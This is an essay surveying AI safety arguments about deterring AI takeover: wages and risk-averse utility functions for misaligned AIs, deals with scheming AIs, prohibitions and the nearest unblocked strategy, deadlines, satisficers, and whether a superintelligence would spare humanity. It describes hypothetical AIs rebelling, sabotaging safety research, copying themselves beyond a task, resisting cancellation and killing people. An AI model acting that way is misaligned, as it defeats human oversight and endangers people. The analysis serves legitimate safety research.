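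Another commenter thought that B would be close to zero for a misaligned AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and we couldn't credibly promise to share the future with it. If B is 1 rather than 70, the AI in the example needs only about a 1.5% chance of success. But trade doesn't require shared values, since a paperclip maximizer can earn money from people who have no interest in paperclips. B depends on whether people would let the AI keep and spend that money, and on how much the AI wants. People are unlikely to sell an AI most of the galaxy, so if its utility keeps rising in proportion to its paperclips, even a vast lawful fortune might be worth almost nothing to it.

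Barnett also points out that the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him, even though almost no one fully shares his values. That is good evidence about a world where laws protect people and no individual is much stronger than everyone else combined, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could defeat everyone else at once.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Developers might be able to change each quantity in the inequality. Carlsmith divides the methods into shaping an AI's motives and shaping its options. He thinks the field has concentrated too much on extremes, such as building an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or building security that would hold no matter what the AI wanted. Societies prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to work perfectly.

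A small reward can deter a bid for power as much as a large punishment, which is some reason to prefer rewards to threats. In the starting case, raising the threshold from 60% to 80% takes either a reward of 20 points (raising B from 60 to 80) or a punishment of 100 (lowering F from 0 to −100). Carlsmith also urges great care about making failure worse for AIs, for both ethical and practical reasons.

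Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to safety checks. They argue that a misaligned AI currently has little to lose by rebelling, because it would soon be modified or shut down if it openly started making paperclips. If it earned regular wages, it would risk losing them by rebelling.

People might have to offer an AI a great deal to dissuade it from rebelling. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of seizing the universe. Its expected gain from rebelling is half the universe, so people would have to offer it more than half. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will deliver, they would have to offer about 98%. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want developers to make AIs risk-averse in resources, so that each extra dollar is worth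 less to the AI than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100.

They recommend a particular form, constant absolute risk aversion:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With α at 0.01, the AI's utility cannot exceed 1, and $394 gives it 0.98. A 50% chance of the universe has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A 51% chance of receiving x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is above about $393. Thornley and MacAskill put the offer needed at about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. If the AI is 90% confident that it will be paid, a little over $81 is enough.

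However, no sum will work if the AI thinks successful rebellion is more likely than payment. With a 51% chance of payment, cooperation can never be worth more than 0.51, so an AI with a 60% chance of taking over will rebel no matter how much it is offered. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the scheme fails for AIs that are nearly certain of success. They intend it for earlier, less powerful AIs, which could help with the research needed to make later AIs safe.

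More risk aversion isn't always better. An AI with a much higher α might prefer trying to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success to a 51% chance of being paid $394. An AI with a much lower α can still be deterred from gambling on the universe, but it takes a larger offer. When α is 0.000001, the AI is nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, and an offer of about $3.94 million would be enough.

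One objection is that a clever AI would reason its way out of such odd preferences, since few people would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of everything. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the preferences are consistent, so nobody can exploit the AI by offering it a series of trades. The preferences also don't change as the AI gets richer. And an AI that dislikes each of several independent gambles also dislikes taking them all together, so repetition gives it no reason to start gambling. The AI could therefore keep these preferences on reflection, though training might not produce them in the first place.

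A more troubling objection is that good behaviour may not be the safe option for a risk-averse AI. Suppose an AI wants as many blue paperclips and as few red ones as possible, and its risk aversion, α, is 0.01 per paperclip. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. If people's activities carry some risk of disaster, such an AI might want to take control to prevent it. Thornley and MacAskill answer that wages would let the AI soften a disaster, which it values almost as highly as preventing one, but they admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill advise companies not to give this kind of risk aversion to an AI that maximises welfare without constraints.

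### Training AIs to avoid gambles

Developers can't train an AI on a real chance to take over the world, so it would have to learn risk aversion from small gambles and keep it when the stakes were enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues studied this in Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained the model to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes. According to Thornley and MacAskill, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

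In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried teaching models a general disposition instead of answers to gambles. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to act as though the description were always in their instructions. The training prompts were open-ended situations, such as decisions about personal finance or research budgets. The test used choices between two options with numerical probabilities, which the training had not included. In one test item, the model has $70,000 and can choose either an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. With either option, it otherwise loses everything. The second gamble is worth nearly fifty times as much on average, but a model with the intended degree of risk aversion picks the first.

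The trained models chose about as well as models trained directly on the menus. Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task or replacing the numbers with words like "likely". In these tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on menus. For the two Gemma models, training on menus worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down every favourable gamble in a test of borderline cases.

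All four models also came to show a stronger preference for quick rewards. An AI with that preference might have less reason to wait for a better chance at power, but it might also be harder to win over with payments in the distant future.

Ordinary training changes risk attitudes too. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty made them more risk-averse. Newer models seem to be becoming less so. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller guaranteed amount, and looked for the guaranteed amount at which they switched. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality. Many recent models calculate each option's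 average payment and choose the larger one, with surprisingly little regard for what is at stake or whether an option is legal.

Claude Opus 5 is an exception and is more cautious, while Opus 5.5 is so averse to risk that it often refuses to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't inevitably make models risk-neutral. They also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. Their gambles all had even odds, so they are weak evidence of how models would treat a small chance of an enormous prize. Still, maximising expected payments is the opposite of what Thornley and MacAskill want. If models did the same with real resources, deals with misaligned AIs would become far more expensive.

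### Offers that an AI could believe

Deals might still be possible with AIs that aren't risk-averse if their own prospects are poor. Redwood Research argues that an early AI's help could be very valuable to people even if the AI has almost no chance of taking over. Suppose people have a 60% chance of keeping control of the future without the AI's help and an 80% chance with it. If the AI refuses to help, it expects to get 1% of the future's resources. People offer it 3% if they keep control, and it thinks there is a 50% chance they will honour the promise. Accepting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 3% = 1.2% to the AI, so it accepts. People keep 97% of a future they have an 80% chance of controlling, which raises their expected share from 60% to 77.6%.

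In return, the AI could show people how it is misaligned, point out security holes, stop sabotaging safety research or reveal the secret signals it uses with other AIs. Since AIs can't own property or sue, Redwood Research suggests that companies pay into a foundation whose trustees would have a duty to serve the AI's interests. Much of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had done what it agreed to do.

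The AI has good reasons to doubt such offers. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) points out that people have a lot of control over what an AI knows. A developer can invent the negotiation as a test, and the AI may have no way to tell. By default, the AI also forgets the conversation, while the company keeps whatever the AI has admitted. If the AI reveals its misalignment and gets nothing in return, it has made its position worse.

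Small payments help with this, because a company can make them often and build a record of keeping its word. Thornley and MacAskill add that a sufficiently risk-averse AI cares more about how believable an offer is than about its size. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that its developer will pay it $394 and only a 50% chance that a hostile group will pay it anything, the group can't win it over even by offering the whole universe. The same preference would work against a developer with a reputation for breaking promises.

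Thornley and MacAskill address the worry that paying a misaligned AI would make it more dangerous by comparing the wages to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine adds little to their ability to stage a coup but may make them less inclined to try. The comparison is fair for a wage of 10 cents a day, but it is less reassuring for an AI that demands a noticeable share of the world's resources.

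People offering a deal also need a way to know what they would get from it. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that an AI might admit to being misaligned but be unable to prove it to sceptics. An aligned model might also accept a deal for no particular reason, so Redwood Research suggests compensating only AIs that really were scheming and could help.

Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, would prioritize deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that neither has to rely on a long-term promise. A company could pay an AI straight away for pointing out a real security hole. Such a deal would be much harder to arrange for research on aligning later AIs, because people may not know for years whether the work was any good. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, a five-year delay raises the price of that research from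 $394 to about $633, as long as the AI still thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

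## Limited goals, prohibitions and competing motives

Wages and credible promises make good behaviour more rewarding for an AI. Developers could also shape its goals, by limiting what it wants or by penalising the methods they fear it would use.

Penalizing an act doesn't remove an agent's reason to do it. In *Instrumental pressure*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines a paperclip maximizer that gains 1 unit of utility for each paperclip and loses 1,000,000 for killing a human. Turning a person's body into 1,000 paperclips would score 1,000 − 1,000,000 = −999,000, so the AI leaves the person alone. But the paperclips still raise the score, since killing someone without making any would score −1,000,000. Yudkowsky calls this contribution "instrumental pressure". An act's usefulness for the agent's goal raises its expected utility, even if something else keeps it far below the best alternative.

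The pressure starts to affect what the AI does when its options change. Suppose the AI finds a way to turn people into paperclips without doing anything its utility function counts as killing, but the method yields only 900 paperclips per person. Each person converted then scores +900, so the AI does it unless it has a better use for the time and energy.

The AI also has a reason to look for such a method. With eight billion people, the method would be worth 7.2 trillion paperclips, so even a one in a million chance of finding it is worth 7.2 million. Programmers could add a penalty for looking, but Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might then find something very similar that the penalty doesn't cover, such as building a separate calculator to do the looking. The idea of instrumental pressure fits less well if a fixed rule decides which questions the system thinks about, because the paperclips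 it could gain from the forbidden search then don't affect whether it searches. Yudkowsky still warns that similar pressures may arise in systems that don't seem to choose actions by their outcomes.

### Patching one plan at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what could happen if programmers kept adding penalties to an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When it gets smarter, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, so it plans research on a new one. They forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on anyone, so it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying people to do it, then advertising heroin to volunteers. After the last patch, it goes back to taking out the rubbish and the problem seems solved.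 Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit, it realises that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

This takes so many patches because each time the programmers forbid a plan, the AI moves to the one with the next-highest score. Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 99, a new drug 98 and telling jokes 40, with hundreds of similar drug plans scoring between 40 and 98. If the programmers forbid heroin, the AI switches to cocaine. It goes back to telling jokes only after they have forbidden every plan that scores above 40, including those they haven't thought of.

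Arbital predicts the problem when an agent searches for whatever serves its goal, the domain is too complicated for anyone to list the close substitutes for a banned action, and the programmers can't state exactly what they value. Banning the centre square in noughts and crosses works because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares is a close substitute. Chess is too complicated for such a check, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need to patch a list of good moves. Drugs are harder because the word "poisonous" covers a very complicated set of molecules. People exploit similar gaps when a law bans a profitable scheme and they switch to one just outside its wording.

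Christiano commented that sensible people were unlikely to build a system that maximises something while excluding a list of bad solutions, because that looked "totally doomed". He took the problem as an argument against that design. Yudkowsky suspected that advanced agents of other designs would also, at some point, pick the highest-scoring plan from a large set. Arbital suggests letting an AI use only the kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of everything they haven't forbidden. This would also prevent the AI from using good plans that nobody expected.

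Carlsmith is more hopeful about prohibitions. If developers really controlled an AI's inhibitions, they could make it averse to taking over, lying, manipulating people, hacking, and doing anything people wouldn't approve of at the time. Those prohibitions would cover both the cocaine and the advertisements. Carlsmith also thinks prohibitions work better when an AI has only a few routes to power. If it can succeed only by hacking data centres or lying to people, fairly imprecise training against obvious misbehaviour might be enough. This is a good reply to the heroin story, whose programmers wrote very narrow rules, but it depends on training the AI to be averse to everything the prohibitions cover, not just to things that resemble the examples it saw.

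### Making sure of one paperclip

If an AI has a very limited goal, developers might not need to forbid much. The standard warning against relying on this is Bostrom's example of an AI that aims to make one paperclip and takes over the world to check that it has succeeded, because it can never completely rule out that it imagined the paperclip or misremembers making it.

Carlsmith replies that even a 1% chance of losing the paperclip makes takeover a bad way to check. The same reasoning applies to any level of doubt. If the AI's doubt is d, a perfect check can't raise its confidence by more than d, so it shouldn't accept a risk greater than d to get one. It can also easily reduce its doubt before it tries anything drastic. If a few more looks bring the doubt down from one in a thousand to one in a billion, a takeover is only worth attempting if the risk of losing the paperclip is below one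 in a billion. Some doubts won't shrink with more looks, but seizing resources may not reduce those either. For example, if the AI suspects that its cameras are faulty, using more computers to analyse the same pictures won't resolve that doubt.

This reply is much weaker if the AI wants its paperclip to keep existing. If the AI sees a 5% chance that someone will throw the paperclip away, and controlling the world would prevent that, it could accept nearly a 5% risk of losing the paperclip while trying to take control. "Keep one paperclip in existence" sounds almost as modest as "have made one paperclip", but it gives the AI an interest in what people do for as long as the paperclip lasts.

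### Deadlines

A goal with a deadline gives the agent nothing to gain after the deadline passes. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that if someone wants coffee within five minutes, and the AI can't take over the world in that time, takeover doesn't help it deliver the coffee. Carlsmith later gave the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. More computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to break into other machines and use them.

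Asking for something "as soon as possible" doesn't set a deadline. Gallow's milk-delivering agent won't delay the milk to gather resources, but after delivering it, the agent could keep checking forever that the milk had arrived, since a late delivery is still better than none. If the order is for milk within ten minutes, the agent has no reason to keep checking after that, because a late delivery wouldn't meet the order.

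A faster AI needs a shorter deadline. Five minutes is too short to fight a war, but it may be long enough for a program to copy itself to another computer, and the copy might keep running after the coffee has arrived. The AI gains nothing if the copy keeps running, but it has no reason to prevent that either.

Deadlines also rule out harmless plans that are slow. Suppose the coffee assistant's kitchen machine is broken and there is a 25% chance that the colleague notices a missing cup, so taking the cup scores 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. With plenty of time, the assistant walks to the café instead, which scores 8.1. If the coffee has to arrive within ten minutes, the fifteen-minute trip to the café takes too long, so the assistant takes the cup.

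A goal that repeats is harder to judge. Suppose an AI has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. If it tore up the planet to recount this year's paperclips, people might fight back and endanger next year's. After a few thousand recounts, that danger is surely greater than the chance of a mistake in the count, so the AI has a good reason not to keep checking. But if the order has no final year, the AI also has an unlimited future to protect. That gives it a reason to stay running and, if it can do so safely, to stop anyone from cancelling the order.

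Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs that optimise over unlimited time. He thinks AIs with short time horizons could do a lot of useful work, such as looking for back doors in code or judging whether another AI's action is suspicious. But customers will also want an AI that helps a company grow over five years or manages their retirement savings. Long horizons could also arise by accident. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might come to care about minimising harm in the distant future.

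### Penalties for side effects

Programmers could penalise any large change to the world apart from the task itself, instead of listing forbidden acts. Suppose a takeover would add 0.001 to the AI's confidence that it has made its paperclip, and would change the world by a million units on some scale. If the penalty for each unit of change is only a millionth of a paperclip, the AI would gain 0.001 from the takeover and lose 1. This has a clear advantage over patching because the programmers don't have to foresee how the AI might take over.

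Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. If the AI compares the world with how it was at the start, it may have a reason to stop people from changing things. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it done nothing, it avoids this problem but can have a reason to undo the benefits of its own work. For example, an AI doctor's assistant that saves a patient's life also causes everything the patient does afterwards. Unless the programmers count the patient's later years as part of the task, they are a side effect that the assistant has a reason to reduce.

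An impact penalty doesn't penalize effects that its measure leaves out, so the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy can return. An AI penalized for moving matter but not for changing opinions would prefer to get its way by persuasion. Some tasks also can't be done without large effects. A cure for cancer changes a great many lives, so a penalty small enough to permit the cure may also permit other changes of that size.

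### Agents that settle for enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts a good enough result instead of looking for the best one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) considers a satisficer that wants an expected 9 paperclips, so it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A paperclip maximizer in its place would expect to make at least as many, so the satisficer could also reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximizer. This may be easier than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers may be just as dangerous as maximizers unless their programmers rule out this kind of rewriting.

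A commenter supplied a case in which the satisficer has to rewrite itself. It is a contestant on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it refuses those it gets 10. The contestant knows that it would accept the 9, since 9 is good enough, so it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips and misses its target. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The contestant therefore turns itself into a maximizer before the toss. (It wouldn't need to if it could choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it, but then it would be behaving like a maximizer anyway.)

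Other commenters objected that this depends on what "good enough" means. Armstrong's satisficer has a target for the average number of paperclips. A designer could instead cap the value of the paperclips, so that every paperclip after the ninth is worth nothing.

| Prospect | Agent with a target average of 9 | Agent that values only the first 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | Satisfied | Scores 9, its maximum |
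| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | Satisfied | Scores 8.1 and would prefer more certainty |
| 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101, otherwise none | Satisfied | Scores almost nothing |

The capped agent has no reason to rewrite itself on the game show, because it values nine and ten paperclips equally. But it is still a maximizer, and it may keep working to make its nine paperclips more certain. The agent with a target average can stop, but it would also settle for a tiny chance at an enormous prize.

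*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) makes an argument like Armstrong's. If a very lazy person could build hard-working genies to serve them, that might be the laziest thing to do. Similarly, a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy.

These arguments show that building a maximizer would be good enough for a satisficer, but not that it would choose to build one, because many harmless plans are also good enough. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds might just go to the café. One that takes the plan requiring the least effort would probably do the same for an easy errand, but might build a maximizer for a very hard one. So a forecaster has to know how the agent chooses among acceptable plans, which the "good enough" criterion doesn't specify.

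Adding a rule that the agent must stay satisfied doesn't solve this. A commenter on Armstrong's essay pointed out that an AI which must never let its expected utility fall below the target could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached it, so that no new information could lower its expectations.

Yudkowsky also doubts that companies would be content with an easygoing AI. If one escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, he argues, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn as part of its general search for a win. Someone could build a version that gives away a pawn or two when a win is certain, but that version wouldn't be simpler. This is a reason to expect companies to prefer persistent AIs for hard problems, but it doesn't follow that the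 persistence has to extend to every goal or continue without limit.

### One ambitious motive among many

Training might give an AI a hundred motives that nobody intended. Yudkowsky thinks at least one of them could probably always be satisfied a little better with more energy, and that this is enough to make the AI want to enclose the whole Sun to collect its power. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that one ambitious motive gives an AI some reason to take over, but that its other motives may outweigh this reason.

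In his earlier framework he imagines someone who cares about spending the next week with their family and about making a single paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip endlessly, but they would first have to leave home for a month of hacking and construction. If the week with their family is worth 50 to them and the extra certainty about the paperclip is worth 0.1, they stay at home. They would do so even if nothing prohibited the takeover and they had no fear that it would fail.

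A competing motive keeps an agent from an act only when the act conflicts with that motive, and a more capable agent may find a way to satisfy both. For example, wanting to spend time with family wouldn't restrain someone who could take over the world and still have that time. Thorstad's concern for other people, which kept him from robbing a bank, is harder to reconcile with the act because robbing a bank involves harming them.

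### Acting by rules and virtues

All the goals considered so far are about results. An agent can also judge an action by what kind of action it is, such as whether it is a lie. In Carlsmith's example, an agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that wanted there to be as few lies as possible would instead have a reason to take control of everyone who might tell one.

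Agents motivated only by rules or virtues seem largely exempt from instrumental convergence. Power helps an agent bring about results, but it doesn't make what the agent says now any more honest. Carlsmith would like AIs to follow instructions in the same way, so that an AI told to shut down would do so because that is the instruction, even though it could then follow no more instructions. An AI that cared about the results of its obedience could behave much worse. A participant in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard* imagines an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power. The AI might lock that person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it could, and hand over the power later.

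Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will act as if they maximise a consistent utility function, because otherwise others could exploit them. Carlsmith doubts that this excludes agents with rules and virtues. An agent that won't lie can have perfectly consistent preferences at any one moment. Its preferences change over time, because today it cares about not lying today and tomorrow it will care about not lying tomorrow. The agent may lose something through this change, but it matters how much. Carlsmith remarks that people who want to succeed usually gain more from going to the gym or practising public speaking than from making their preferences perfectly consistent.

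The escape is only partial, because people also want AIs to get results. An AI that has to make money for its owner over ten years without breaking the law would often make more by breaking it, so the rule has to hold despite that incentive. Carlsmith notes that the classic argument for takeover, in which the AI finds a route that its inhibitions don't block, applies even to an AI with ideal human virtues, which would take over in a way consistent with those virtues.

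The rule also has to outweigh what the AI would gain by breaking it. An absolute rule would guarantee that. But almost any statement has a small chance of misleading someone, so an AI that put avoiding lies before everything else might say nothing, or spend its time reducing the chance that it had lied. Carlsmith therefore favours rules with a large but limited weight, which means a big enough gain could still outweigh them.

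An agent with a rule about its own conduct might also get someone else to do what the rule forbids. Another participant in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 2* compares a pure aversion to doing something oneself to disgust at picking up insects. People who feel this disgust are often happy for somebody else to pick up the insects, and might choose to lose the disgust if it got in their way. Most people's aversion to murder is more robust because they also care about the victim. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that an AI's desires about outcomes would gradually suppress its virtues. It also suggests that human honesty and helpfulness may depend on a balance of power, which wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence.

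A sincerely held moral rule isn't always safe. Some philosophers argue that people shouldn't have children, because nobody can consent to the harms of being born. An AI that interpreted its duty to avoid harm this way might be conscientious and still endanger humanity.

Carlsmith's main reason for hope is that an AI's rules don't have to be exactly right. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Such an AI could still refuse to deceive people in all the situations that matter. He compares this to recognising a cat in an unusual photograph, which takes a less exact idea of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out statements that aren't honest enough and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest thing to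 say.

A filter that rejects prohibited plans becomes less reliable as the AI searches through more plans. Suppose an AI tries to reject dishonest plans, but for every million plans it examines, it mistakes one deceptive plan for an honest one. If it compares only ten plans before acting, it will almost never make this mistake. But if it searches a billion plans for the one that makes the most money, about a thousand deceptive plans will get through the filter, and it may choose one of them because deception can be very profitable.

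## Would a powerful AI spend a little to keep humans alive?

Developers might not need a perfect rule against killing people if an AI could leave people alive using almost none of its resources and had some small reason to do so. Both sides of a long-running dispute about AI takeover accept that sparing humanity would take few resources, but they disagree about whether an AI that had taken over would do so.

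Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That counts only the energy in their food, and growing the food takes far more. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone, since nearly everything it could want is somewhere else.

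### Seventy-seven dollars

In his 2024 essay about the Sun, Yudkowsky compares such an AI to the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If Arnault has $170 billion, the same fraction of his wealth is about $77, and he won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich. Likewise, an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a "Dyson sphere") has slightly less energy if it leaves a gap for Earth. If it gets nothing in return, it does better by closing the gap, however small the gain.

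*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth takes some work. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap wouldn't stay in line with the planet on its own. The collectors would also give off enough heat to cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. And the AI starts out on Earth, where it could cool its computers with the oceans and turn rock into space probes. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that most people could easily afford to give sugar to the nearest anthill but don't.

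Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for others would have been right. One thought the comparison would be fairer if humanity were asking to keep something it already has rather than asking for a present. Another imagined a very advanced AI replying that it has had countless predecessors, and that if it gave humanity an Earth, all the others would want one too.

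Yudkowsky's defence is that the comparison makes a narrow point. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. That seems right, and it means the comparison refutes only the argument from the size of the solar system. It gives no reason to think that an AI wouldn't want to spare people.

### Hot dogs and buns

People might try to trade with the AI for their sunlight, but Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if the Oreo were worth that much to Arnault, he could buy one for less elsewhere.

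Optimists sometimes reply by citing Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which implies that a country can gain from trading even with one that is worse at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
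| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both goods faster. But in the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so both gain by trading at two buns per hot dog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and trading has saved Freedonia an hour of work and Sylvania five.

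The table compares trading with living apart, so it assumes that both countries continue to exist. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), an essay responding to Yudkowsky, points out that Ricardo's model assumes each party owns itself and can refuse to trade. If the dictator of one country conquered the other, dividing the work efficiently between them would still make sense, but whether that was good or bad for the conquered people would depend on what the dictator wanted. Horses could never refuse, so we can't use the theory to predict what would happen to them once people had cars.

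Suppose Freedonia could seize Sylvania's fields with two hours of work, and the fields would save it ten. Conquest would then gain Freedonia eight hours, while trade would gain it one. As *Comparative advantage and AI* explains, the theorem shows that two traders do at least as well as they would alone, but one might do even better by killing the other and taking their property. European colonists, for example, traded a great deal with Native Americans and still took most of the land.

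Economists have other reasons to expect restraint. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft severely enough, and would rather do so than put up with it, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish it but can move to the territory of a rival AI, it limits what it takes so that they don't leave. Even if they are trapped, a patient AI may act like a ruler who taxes people lightly enough that they keep producing. If it would rather steal than rule, people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, which gives it a reason to pay in advance for goods they haven't yet produced. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

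Thompson's argument about taxation fits an AI that still depends on human work much better than one that could replace it. Suppose people produce 100 units a year of something the AI wants. It can take all 100 now and ruin them, or take 40 every year, which gives it more in total by the third year. But if its own machines could produce 1,000 units a year on the same land, both plans are worse for the AI than clearing the land. Patience then makes things worse for people, because a patient AI is more willing to wait while the machines are built.

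### A billionth of everything

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) gives several reasons why a truly indifferent AI might not leave people alone. It could burn living things for energy. Even if it had no interest in people's bodies, they would freeze if it used up the Sun. People who had just built one superintelligence might also build another that could threaten the first, and Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever.

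Paul Christiano replied in a comment that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. The energy in living things is negligible compared with that in the rest of the universe, and keeping Earth livable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend far less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have almost nothing to fear from humans. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that several superintelligent police officers for each human wouldn't use much energy compared with the human's body.

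If so little is at stake, a very weak preference about people can decide what happens to them. An AI willing to give up a hundred-millionth of its resources to keep them alive will do so if that takes only a billionth, but one that slightly prefers them dead will kill them even if it gains no resources.

Christiano thinks AIs are quite likely to have a slight preference for keeping people alive, because he expects them to have messy preferences, as people do. Humanity spends much more than a trillionth of its output, or about $100 a year, on protecting the environment and on avoiding the deaths of strangers whom people mostly don't care about. He thinks there are many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that makes this very unlikely.

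Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, for several reasons. If several powerful AIs are fighting each other, one of them may need to seize resources from people at once, because a delay of even a few days can decide who gets the resources, though it hardly changes how much there is to share. A fairly weak AI might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it has no other way to make sure they can't stop it. Some AIs might also dislike people, or want something more specific than resources in general, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. These are his main reasons, and they have little to do with an AI wanting people's atoms. He thinks an AI could also kill everyone out of pure indifference, but he finds this less likely than any of the other routes.

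On this view, people may be in more danger while AIs are still struggling for control than after one of them has won, because an AI with only a slim advantage may not be able to use resources to keep people alive without risking defeat.

### The wholly indifferent AI

Soares answered that his essay was about an AI with no concern for humans at all, and he added a sentence at the start to say so. He had met many people who thought that even this kind of AI would leave them alone, and he wanted to correct that mistake first. He acknowledged that the essay alone couldn't show that AI would probably kill everyone, because that also requires an argument that the AI wouldn't care about humans. He argues this separately, and believes that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

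Shulman didn't think this settled the matter. An AI with no affection for people might still keep some alive for trade or scientific study, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. Since this would take so few of its resources, even weak reasons like these could be enough. Soares had considered some of these reasons elsewhere and found them unconvincing, though he accepted that an AI might store people's minds and sell them to aliens.

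They also disagreed about how to warn the public. Shulman argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that everyone will almost certainly die, if that isn't true, could frighten them into supporting a cause they would otherwise care less about. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said he had spent little time on the exact fate of the survivors because he was mostly concerned with making the future of the whole universe wonderful, and humanity would lose that either way.

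Soares is right that an all-powerful AI with no reason at all to keep people alive would probably kill them, and Christiano's arguments don't really contradict this. But a forecast of what an actual AI would do depends heavily on how likely it is to be completely indifferent to whether people live.

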